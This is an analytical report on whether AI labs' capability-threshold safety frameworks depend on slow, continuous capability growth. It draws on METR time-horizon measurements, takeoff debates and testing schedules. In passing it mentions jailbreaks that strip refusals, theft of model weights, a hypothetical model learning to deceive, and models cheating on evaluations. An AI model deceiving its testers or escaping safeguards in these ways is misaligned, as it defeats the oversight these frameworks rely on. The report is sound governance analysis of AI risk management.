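# Does step-by-step AI safety governance depend on slow, continuous capability growth?

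## Capability-threshold frameworks and the case for improving them step by step

Since 2023, a growing number of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, have published policies for dealing with catastrophic risk. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, used this term to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes. In most of these policies, the company names the levels of capability at which a model would become dangerous, promises to test its models for them, and sets out the protections that each level requires. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. This report calls policies with this design capability-threshold frameworks.

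The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was called ARC Evals in 2023. It used the term "responsible scaling", where scaling means making models more capable, through more computation in training or through better methods. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals and the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the framework behind it. The core of the policy was a promise to pause scaling whenever Anthropic's ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) the next May. By the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a policy. Nine of them named capability thresholds, and eight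 gave conditions for halting development. The policies were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with one.

### One commitment worked through

Such a framework is built from if-then commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place." Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR in 2023 to define these policies and argue for them publicly, wrote a primer on if-then commitments that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model with the same expertise would make expert advice available to anyone with access to it.

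To define the capability, Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, no specialist background, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. If the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, the model has crossed the threshold, which he calls a "tripwire".

Two safeguards then become mandatory. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice. Training the model to refuse does not achieve this, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that make a model drop its restrictions. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the model's learned numbers. Anyone who has the weights can undo the refusal training, so even a perfect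 defence against jailbreaks would give little protection after a theft.

Developers can check whether a model has got this far with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would make severe harm possible. The ideal evaluation would recruit novices, give half of them the model, tell all of them to build a weapon, and count the successes in each group. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes a series of substitutes, each easier to run but less informative than the one before. Testers can set laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps but use a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. They can have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices over chat, see where the novices get stuck, and build quick tests from the transcripts. Or they can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which was the most common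 kind of test when he wrote.

Answering questions is much easier than coaching someone through a weapons project, so a model that does badly on the questions is probably far from the threshold, while one that does well may or may not be close to it. A low score is reassuring only if the testers made a serious effort at elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show what it can do, because a different prompt, extra tools or further training might improve the score.

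One advantage of easy tests is that models pass them early, so a developer can start on the safeguards as soon as the tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. The safety margin is the gap between the level at which the tests give warning and the level at which a model is dangerous. In 2023, Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for a sixfold margin, so that a model that fell just short of the warning level on one test should not be dangerous by the next.

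If a model gains a dangerous capability before the matching safeguard is ready, Karnofsky's commitment says the developer should not deploy the model, or even store it, until the safeguard is ready. He adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once the warnings start. Under Anthropic's first policy, if a test raised an alarm and the protections were missing, the company would pause training and investigate further. If the alarm proved false, it would write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the alarm was correct, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next safety level and put that level's protections against theft in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down the weights, have the chief executive and the head of security decide whether to delete them, hold a post-mortem, and revise the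 policy to prevent a recurrence.

The other two companies made broadly similar promises, with different test intervals and more or less room for discretion.

| First framework | Thresholds | When to test | If safeguards are not ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | AI Safety Levels, with only the next dangerous level defined | Every 4x in effective compute, and every three months | Pause training |
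| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Low" to "critical" in four risk categories | Continually, including at every increase above 2x in effective compute | No release above "medium" risk, no further development above "high", counting the effect of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Critical Capability Levels in four domains | An aim of every 6x in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Put deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |

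METR also drafted an exception. A developer could continue scaling if it had strong reason to think that others were pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models and it had no other way to reduce the risk, but it would have to say openly that its scaling was no longer safe. In his primer, Karnofsky recommends such clauses for early voluntary commitments. He expects regulation to be necessary in the long run because he thinks voluntary promises will not stop companies from pursuing large commercial opportunities.

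### The incremental defence

None of the three companies presented its framework as finished. Anthropic called its commitments a "current best guess" and, in the policy, likened the work to building an airplane while flying it. It had not defined its fourth safety level, and promised only to do so before training a model that reached the third. OpenAI labelled its document "Beta", described its thresholds as speculative, and called the framework a "living document", a phrase it kept in a later announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described Google DeepMind's version as exploratory and expected it to change significantly. A critic complained in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that the document often uses the word "aim" but never "commit".

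Karnofsky (2024) makes the fullest argument that this is not a defect, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published that December. He discloses in the article that he is married to the president of Anthropic and through her has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He had also helped to develop the instrument he was defending. Given these interests, his argument has to be judged on its merits, and it is a serious one.

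The case for step-by-step improvement starts from risk management in older industries. Nuclear regulators can quantify risk because they focus on a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. Drug regulators ask for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. Karnofsky found no comparable basis for assessing AI-assisted weapons production. There were no dangerous systems to examine, no past incidents, no data on how often incidents occur, and no high-assurance safety programmes to copy. Well-grounded answers might not be possible until clearly dangerous systems existed, when the risk could already be large. If other industries were a guide, mature practice could take decades to develop.

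Karnofsky disagrees both with people who would delay AI development because of this immaturity and with people who would delay regulation. He thinks neither position is appealing or realistic once one sees how long the wait might be. He proposes that AI companies manage risk the way they develop products. A software firm releases a "minimum viable product", the roughest version that anyone can use, and improves it as problems emerge. A company can likewise try out an if-then commitment, find that a test is useless or a safeguard impractical, and publish a better version. He even says that critics should focus less on the frameworks' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise them and whether the companies resolve the open questions they list. He was not very impressed with the companies by that measure, since they had published few revisions.

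Karnofsky's case rests mainly on his view that rigorous commitments were not available, and that the likely alternative to rough ones was to delay all risk management until the risks were much clearer. This seems right as a response to critics who want every threshold justified before anyone adopts it, because practice is the most plausible source of that justification. It is a weaker response to people who want AI development to wait, and Karnofsky answers them mainly by doubting that waiting is realistic.

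Part of Karnofsky's argument was bound to become outdated. By 2025, METR could quote OpenAI's judgment that versions of its "deep research" system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such systems supply some of the evidence Karnofsky lacked, but they also leave less time to use it.

Karnofsky accepts that speed matters. If AI continues to progress at an unprecedented pace, he writes, risk management "ideally will too". In his Carnegie Endowment primer, he says that if extremely dangerous capabilities come within a few years, nobody should assume that if-then commitments will be developed enough to contain them, though the commitments may help. In an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the chance of transformative AI within a few years above 10 percent and said that, in that case, sufficient protections could not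 realistically be ready in time. He also wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause, but he backed the frameworks because people who disagree about how great and how near the danger is could still agree on conditions for stopping.

So the defence is more modest than its product-launch language suggests. Its author claimed only that the frameworks were the fastest available route to something adequate, and that this route might still be too slow.

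### What the defence assumes

A rough framework might be better than none even if no one ever improved it. The incremental defence promises more than that. It holds that companies can adopt imperfect frameworks early and make them good enough, by repeated revision, before the flaws do serious damage. For that to be true, three things have to hold:

1. Warning signs appear before danger does.
2. Warning signs lead to action, so that the developer puts safeguards in place or stops.
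3. Developers revise their rules and safeguards before capability moves past them.

Anthropic's first policy states all three as promises. The company would detect warning signs before a model needed stronger protection, pause training before capability outstripped its existing protections, and define each new safety level before training models at the level below. OpenAI responded to the same timing problem by saying it would try to forecast risks as well as measure them, because many safeguards, such as hardened security, need lead time.

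In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) thought stronger signs of dangerous capability would probably come before a catastrophe, and said his main worry was whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. He estimated that a very good policy, well implemented, might cut the risk tenfold. A commenter found that figure wild because even perfect tests would lead only to a pause of a few years, which might do little if the underlying safety problem is hard. Christiano replied that he was assuming international coordination and a much longer pause if the problem called for it. The tenfold figure therefore describes a far more demanding arrangement than anything a company had published. Christiano claimed only that the early policies reduce risk meaningfully, by creating urgency around protective measures and making a pause more likely if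 those measures come too slowly.

OpenAI's first framework includes a hypothetical scenario in which everything goes as the defence of step-by-step improvement requires. The company's testers discover a much more effective way of prompting its models. Using it, they project that a model still in training will reach "critical" cybersecurity risk within six months. They report this and ask for a fast-track decision. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, the board does not object, and the company halts development until safeguards reduce the risk, which they do. The plan is reasonable, but it could fail if an outsider found the prompting technique first, after the model's release, if the chief executive disagreed, or if the safeguards took a year.

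Software firms can tolerate failures like these because people are still there to fix a bad release. After a catastrophe they may not be, so if any of the three premises fails even once at a high enough level of capability, there may be no next revision. Anthropic's procedure for a model that has overshot the danger level ends with a post-mortem and an updated policy, which works only if the overshoot was survivable and the company still controls the model. If someone has stolen the weights, the company can delete its own copy but not the stolen one.

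Early readers of OpenAI's framework worried that its thresholds were in the wrong place. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was glad that the document was open to revision but thought the "critical" levels were too high, and warned that "if you get this wrong all could be lost". Zach Stein-Perlman, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, feared that a system could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category. Iteration is supposed to catch such mistakes, but it can do so only if something less than a catastrophe reveals them. OpenAI acknowledged a related danger in a footnote on self-improving AI systems, which said that a concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip its ability to anticipate and react.

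Karnofsky could accept all of this and still prefer a rough framework to none. But the defence would then work only if mistakes come early, while models are too weak for them to do much harm, and if capability doesn't grow so much between revisions that a minor mistake becomes fatal.

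## Slow growth, continuous growth and the time a framework needs

A company that improves its safety rules step by step is relying on AI progress to be gradual, which can mean either continuous or slow. Growth is continuous if capability passes through every intermediate level, at any speed, which makes warning signs likely. Growth is slow if it leaves people enough time to respond. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other.

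### Steep but continuous

*Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 forum post on why AI safety researchers disagree, explains continuity with two drawings of a cliff. One is a step function, which jumps from a low value to a high one. The other is a curve that passes through every value in between, but so steeply that it looks the same from a distance.

Continuous growth produces in-between systems, such as models that try to deceive people but are bad at it. In the post's example, a developer trains a large model and keeps testing it on "tripwire" tasks that would reveal deception. If growth is continuous, one training step can't take the model from hopeless at deception to deadly. The developer would see the ability emerging and could slow down, stop, or try out remedies while the problem was still mild. If growth is discontinuous, remedies that worked on weaker models may fail without warning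 at the jump.

One commenter answered with a thought experiment. Someone invents a new learning algorithm and starts a training run. After 24 hours the system is as intelligent as a preschool child, and after another 24 it is superintelligent. This growth is continuous but brings none of the promised benefits. The reply was that the developer would still be choosing to train past the human level, and that sensible overseers would notice and stop the run.

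That reply works for an automatic monitor that checks the run every few minutes, but not for a policy that relies on tests every few months followed by a meeting. Another commenter wrote that continuity stops mattering in practice once the transition takes less time than your "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A capability-threshold framework takes months to complete that cycle.

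Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same argument using Mount Everest as an example. Any spot on its face is about as high as the spot a millimetre away, but the face is still so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

### The dispute over takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. A fast takeoff takes months or less, and a slow one takes years. Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credited with the ideas behind its first framework, proposed an economic test in 2018. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

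Growth can be continuous and still count as fast. A reply under *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI output triples every year and is added to human output. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Total output had already doubled over the four years before that, so the takeoff just counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only half as much as humans, and the takeoff would count as fast, although both curves are smooth. The reply's writer had once given fast takeoff, by this test, a 30 percent chance, and had since raised it to 40 or 50 percent.

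Christiano argued that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because systems well short of superintelligence would already be changing the world. His best-known opponent on this question, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called this framing disingenuous (2021). Yudkowsky objected that it treats the date at which superintelligence becomes reachable as fixed, when that date depends on how one thinks intelligence scales. In the graph he considers correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise shortly before the fast-takeoff line peaks, and it peaks later. A framework depends less on these dates than on the time between the first serious warning and the danger, and slow takeoff gives more of that time on either view.

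A more fundamental disagreement is about which quantity grows smoothly. According to a commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, Yudkowsky expects that people will be able to draw some smooth curves through AI progress afterwards, but doubts that those curves will be the ones with the most practical impact, or that anyone can pick them out in advance. This is a serious problem for a developer who plans around a trend line, since a benchmark score might rise smoothly until some untested ability appears. MIRI's favourite analogy is human evolution. In Alexander's summary, lemurs, gibbons and chimpanzees were all more or less monkey-like, and then a species appeared that could build nuclear weapons and travel to the moon.

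How abrupt progress looks also depends on the horizontal axis. According to the post, the jump made by the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero looks much smaller when plotted against learning effort instead of time. This is a reason to schedule tests by effective compute, as Anthropic's 2023 policy did, and not only by the calendar.

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the gradual view in a 2023 model that Astral Codex Ten describes. He ranks AI systems by the effective compute needed to train them, then estimates how much more is needed to get from a system that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to one that could do all of them. His estimate ranges from one to nine factors of ten, with most weight around four. The model includes rising investment and AI systems that help with AI research, which speed up progress, and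 bottlenecks such as chip manufacturing, which slow it down. He runs many simulations with different input values.

The result is about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of jobs and AI that could do all of them, then one to twelve months to superintelligence. "Could do" means intelligent enough to do the jobs; companies would take longer to actually automate them. Davidson reasonably regards "slow takeoff" as a misnomer for this. A company that rewrote its framework once a year would do so about three times during the first stage and perhaps not at all during the second.

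Alexander stresses that Davidson's model rests on educated guesses. He suspects that forecasters adjust their models until the arrival date matches the prevailing mood, as Davidson's date of 2043 did. He is less suspicious of the takeoff speed because there was no popular number for it to match. When he changed the inputs himself, most changes moved the date but left the explosive shape of the curve intact.

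### Four combinations

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* distinguishes the harms of fast takeoff from those of discontinuous takeoff, either of which can happen without the other. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can.) Fast takeoff leaves society no time to work out a response or to coordinate. Discontinuous takeoff lets capability suddenly exceed existing safety measures and governance.

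| Growth | Example | Effect on the incremental defence |
|---|---|---|
| Slow and continuous | A takeoff lasting years in which each model is a little better than the last | Warnings can appear early enough for companies to build safeguards and revise their rules |
| Fast and continuous | Davidson's final stage, from human level to superintelligence in one to twelve months | Warnings can appear, but safeguards and revisions may arrive too late |
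| Slow and discontinuous | A moratorium keeps training runs small for years while chips improve, then ends, and a developer trains a far larger model | There are years to prepare, but no intermediate model to show what to prepare for |
| Fast and discontinuous | Someone finds a new kind of AI that works much better than deep learning and improves within weeks | There is neither warning nor time |

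The moratorium example suggests that slower is not always safer, because a moratorium produces a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use but have not yet used. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this idea to argue that the safest path is for AGI to arrive soon but take off slowly, since an early start would leave less overhang. An online commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. That seems right, and it means a company can't count on an early start to bring a slow takeoff.

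Fast growth can also be hard to distinguish from discontinuous growth, because a framework detects growth only when somebody runs a test. A capability that doubles every month grows 64-fold in six months, so a developer who tests twice a year would see a jump even though the growth was smooth.

### The timing condition

The time that a framework has can be written as a short inequality. Suppose that a dangerous capability doubles every *d* days, and that the safety margin is *m* doublings, so the danger level is 2 to the power *m* times the level at which tests give warning. Capability then takes *m* × *d* days to get from warning to danger. The framework works only if

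*m* × *d* > testing interval + time to decide + time to build safeguards.

The right-hand side is the response time. It includes the whole testing interval because, in the worst case, capability crosses the warning level the day after a test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the margin is two doublings. The developer tests every 183 days, takes 30 days to decide what to do, and needs 60 days to put safeguards in place, so the response time is 273 days.

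| Doubling time | Time from warning to danger | Compared with 273 days | Margin that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (nearly seven months) | 414 days | 141 days to spare | 1.3 doublings |
| 122 days (four months) | 244 days | 29 days short | 2.2 doublings |
| 89 days (three months) | 178 days | 95 days short | 3.1 doublings |

The developer is equally diligent and growth is continuous in every row, so whether the framework succeeds depends only on the pace of growth. The break-even point is a doubling time of about 137 days.

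More frequent testing would shorten the response time. With tests every three months, it falls to about 181 days, which is comfortable if the doubling time is four months but about three days too long if it is 89 days. Monthly tests would bring it down to 120 days, but the tests themselves take time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts one round of METR's own measurements at a minimum of one to two weeks, because infrastructure breaks and people have to check whether the model cheated.

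Whether growth is slow enough for the framework depends on how long the response takes, and the 60 days for safeguards may be the most generous assumption in the example. If safeguards took a year, the response time would be 578 days, and the framework would fail even at the slowest pace in the table.

A developer can remove the last term by pausing as soon as it decides that the warning is real. Its own model then gets no more capable while the developer builds, so only the first 213 days count. Pausing is enough with a doubling time of four months, but not with one of 89 days. It also requires that the developer really stops and that no competitor reaches the danger level in the meantime.

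Anthropic's first policy depended on stopping in this way. Its sixfold margin in effective compute is about 2.6 doublings, and a fourfold gap between tests can use up two of them. The remaining 0.6 of a doubling might be enough for a decision to pause, but would leave little room to build safeguards while training continued.

The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. If AI systems speed up AI research, each doubling takes less time than the last, and *m* × *d* overstates the time available.

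### Measured doubling times

The best-known estimates of *d* come from METR's work on time horizons. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve for each model, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run unattended.

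In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The doubling time over the whole period was similar, at 196 days, but it was 131 days from 2023 onward (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days from 2024 onward.

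Part of this speed-up came from the choice of tasks. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 had been 165 days. The new tasks lowered the scores of early GPT-4 versions by 35 to 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. In the worked example, the framework passes with a doubling time of 165 days, which gives 330 days, but fails with one of 131 days, which gives 262. METR thinks the new tasks are better, but a change of tasks should not decide whether a safety policy is adequate, as it would in this example.

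Critics have raised several objections to the evidence. *How to game the METR plot* points out that progress in 2025 was between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the original set had just 14 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to contrived tasks and to a small, biased sample of human testers. METR has acknowledged many of these weaknesses. It had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that would take a person eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

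One of the main researchers behind the original work answered some of this in a list of limitations that METR (2026) published. He does not know whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is three and a half hours or six and a half, and he thinks people shouldn't care much whether one model is 10 percent ahead of another. He defends the long-run slope because the tasks range from seconds to many hours, so modest errors in their lengths hardly affect it. But he concedes that if METR has consistently misjudged the longest tasks, it could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. The seven-month figure is therefore the most reliable of the estimates, and the 89-day figure, which matters more for current policy, is the least reliable.

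In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow. The correction cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed older ones less. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, or 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. In another check, METR replaced the model's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its horizon fell to nine hours, because those failures had made the curve shallower and so lengthened the horizon. The horizon is now a poor guide to small differences, since better performance can lower it.

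This kind of noise does not show that progress is slow. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not take the number literally, but she still thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

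A doubling time of about four months became a common estimate. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, and in June Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months". *METR Time Horizons* had earlier interpreted the January data as growth of about tenfold a year, which implies a doubling about every 110 days, compared with threefold a year before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

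There was little sign of that slowdown by November 2026, when METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgment. METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the update itself, adds in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This combination is bad for a framework because rapid progress leaves less room for mistakes while measurement errors grow.

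### A steady index and a faster laboratory

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. Its data to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the rate has held steady since the speed-up.

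The timing condition also applies when growth is measured in points rather than doublings. The time available is then the margin divided by the rate. A margin of 10 points, again for illustration, would last 261 days at 14 points a year. So even steady growth can be slightly too fast for a response time of 273 days.

But Epoch's index mostly covers publicly available models, which may partly explain the steadiness. Between August and October 2026, METR examined data from inside Anthropic, including results for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone looking only at public models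 could argue that the rate had not changed apart from a single jump. Adding the internal models rules out that reading. If the same factor applied to the 10-point margin, the 261 days would shrink to about 137.

The size of the acceleration depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two more of METR's caveats. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more dramatic than it is.

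Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, and also wrote that the speed of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. His reason for secrecy is fair, but the redactions leave regulators and the public unable to check for themselves one of the two numbers on the left-hand side of the timing condition.

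### Why a time horizon is only a proxy for danger

The safety margin is even harder to estimate from these charts, because a time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete in a particular set, while the model's danger depends on whether it can do some specific harmful thing.

Horizons vary widely between kinds of work. METR reports in its list of limitations that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, and that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. A long software horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work.

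Growth rates also differ between capabilities. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without writing out their reasoning first. This matters for safety because people can't read reasoning that a model never writes down. Recent models manage tasks of about three minutes, and that horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. At that rate, a margin of two doublings would last two years, and the framework in the worked example would pass easily. A developer who tracks the wrong capability could misjudge the available time by a factor of three or four.

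When a model has a 50 percent success rate, a malicious user can't always succeed by retrying. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Retrying helps only with the inconsistent tasks. If the model always fails an essential step of an attack, retrying won't complete that step, even if the model's average horizon is long.

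Ramez Naam, a critic of fast-takeoff forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research is much messier than METR's tasks and that models handle far shorter pieces of it. At an 80 percent success rate, he says, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, which had not released it.

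If Naam is right, frameworks have more time than METR's doubling times suggest, at least for dangers that depend on messy, open-ended work. Computer intrusion is probably an exception, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked, and models have improved fastest on easily checked tasks.

Nobody can therefore calculate a safety margin from a chart of software tasks. Karnofsky's threshold for weapons advice depends on a novice's chance of success, and no known number of hours of programming corresponds to that chance. The two doublings in the worked example are an assumption. To replace them with a measurement, a developer would have to test the dangerous capability itself.

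## Whether warning signs appear before danger

Developers look for early warnings with tests that are easier than the dangerous task itself. They repeat these tests at set intervals of training or time, and raise the alarm at a score below the dangerous level. If growth is continuous, a model has to pass through that lower level before it becomes dangerous, but whether anyone notices and understands the warning depends on the tests.

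### How developers try to get early warning

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, shows how an easier task can stand in for a hard one. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. As a checkpoint, Anthropic first tested whether a model could complete a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks on its own. Anthropic considered the threshold out of reach for a model that couldn't. If a model could, Anthropic would start testing for the threshold itself, and it aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then.

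The two- to eight-hour checkpoint was useful only briefly. By early March 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take human experts about 12 hours, with a 50 percent success rate. This didn't mean the model could reliably handle a wide range of such tasks, but Anthropic could no longer learn much about its newest models from the checkpoint. Once a model passes a checkpoint of this kind, the developer knows that the danger may be nearer but can't use the checkpoint to judge how near.

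The second device is a schedule. By 2025, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Its first policy used the same compute threshold but a three-month interval. Anthropic counted the improvements in calendar time because it had no way to measure them. It aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month.

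The worked example allowed 213 days, or six months plus one month, for testing and deciding. If capability doubles every four months, it grows about 3.4-fold in that time, so the warning has to come at least that far below the danger level, even if the developer then stops at once. The policy allowed for improvements made after a test, including by someone who steals the model, but Anthropic admitted that their size was very difficult to estimate. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could limit the next training step to less than a fourfold increase.

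Google DeepMind, which calls a dangerous level of capability a Critical Capability Level (CCL), sets "alert thresholds" on its early-warning tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026, revised version) quotes the company as saying that these should "flag when a CCL may be reached before a risk assessment is conducted again". This is close to the timing condition, since the alert has to go off at least one full testing interval before the CCL is reached. The company says it may test more often, or move the alert, if rapid progress makes its "safety buffer" too small. But it doesn't commit to an interval, so an outsider can't work out how low the alert threshold needs to be.

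Stelling and her co-authors carried out the assessment at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and first published it in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent if it met the highest standard. One researcher first scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, another first scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team read only the published frameworks, so the scores measure what companies promise, not what they do or how good their tests are. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

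One criterion covers how often a company tests. Full marks require testing intervals defined by both time and training progress. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on this criterion.

| Company | Stated occasion for testing | Score for testing frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of elicitation gains | 100% |
| Naver | Every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | 90% |
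| Microsoft | At least every six months | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | First external release, then whenever a new version is materially more capable | 10% |
| OpenAI | No regular interval | 0% |

The first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both named intervals in effective compute. Judging by these scores, both companies later dropped them.

Stelling and colleagues object in particular to Google DeepMind's rule for later versions of a model, which requires a new risk assessment only when automated benchmarks show meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance. They would prefer tests on a regular schedule, because by the time a jump is noticed, it may already be larger than the safeguards can handle.

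The objection is sound, although a performance trigger has the advantage of following capability instead of the calendar. Another weakness of the trigger is that a series of small gains could add up to a dangerous one without any single gain counting as material. A fixed schedule would catch that series but miss a jump that happens entirely between two tests, which is a good reason to use both triggers, as Anthropic did.

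A testing schedule doesn't help with a danger that nobody is testing for. No company scored above 10 percent for having a process to discover unknown kinds of risk. Eight of the twelve also scored 10 percent or less for putting numbers on their danger thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful, which makes a borderline result hard to interpret.

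### When a test shows neither safety nor danger

Karnofsky, the main defender of improving frameworks step by step, came to see this as a basic flaw in the original design. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but could not yet convince a broad audience that it is high. He thinks this zone may be vast and expects Anthropic to remain in it for a long time.

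His example is the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. At a four-month doubling time, capability grows more than fourfold in nine months. Anthropic was still trying to determine what one generation of models could do while it built the next.

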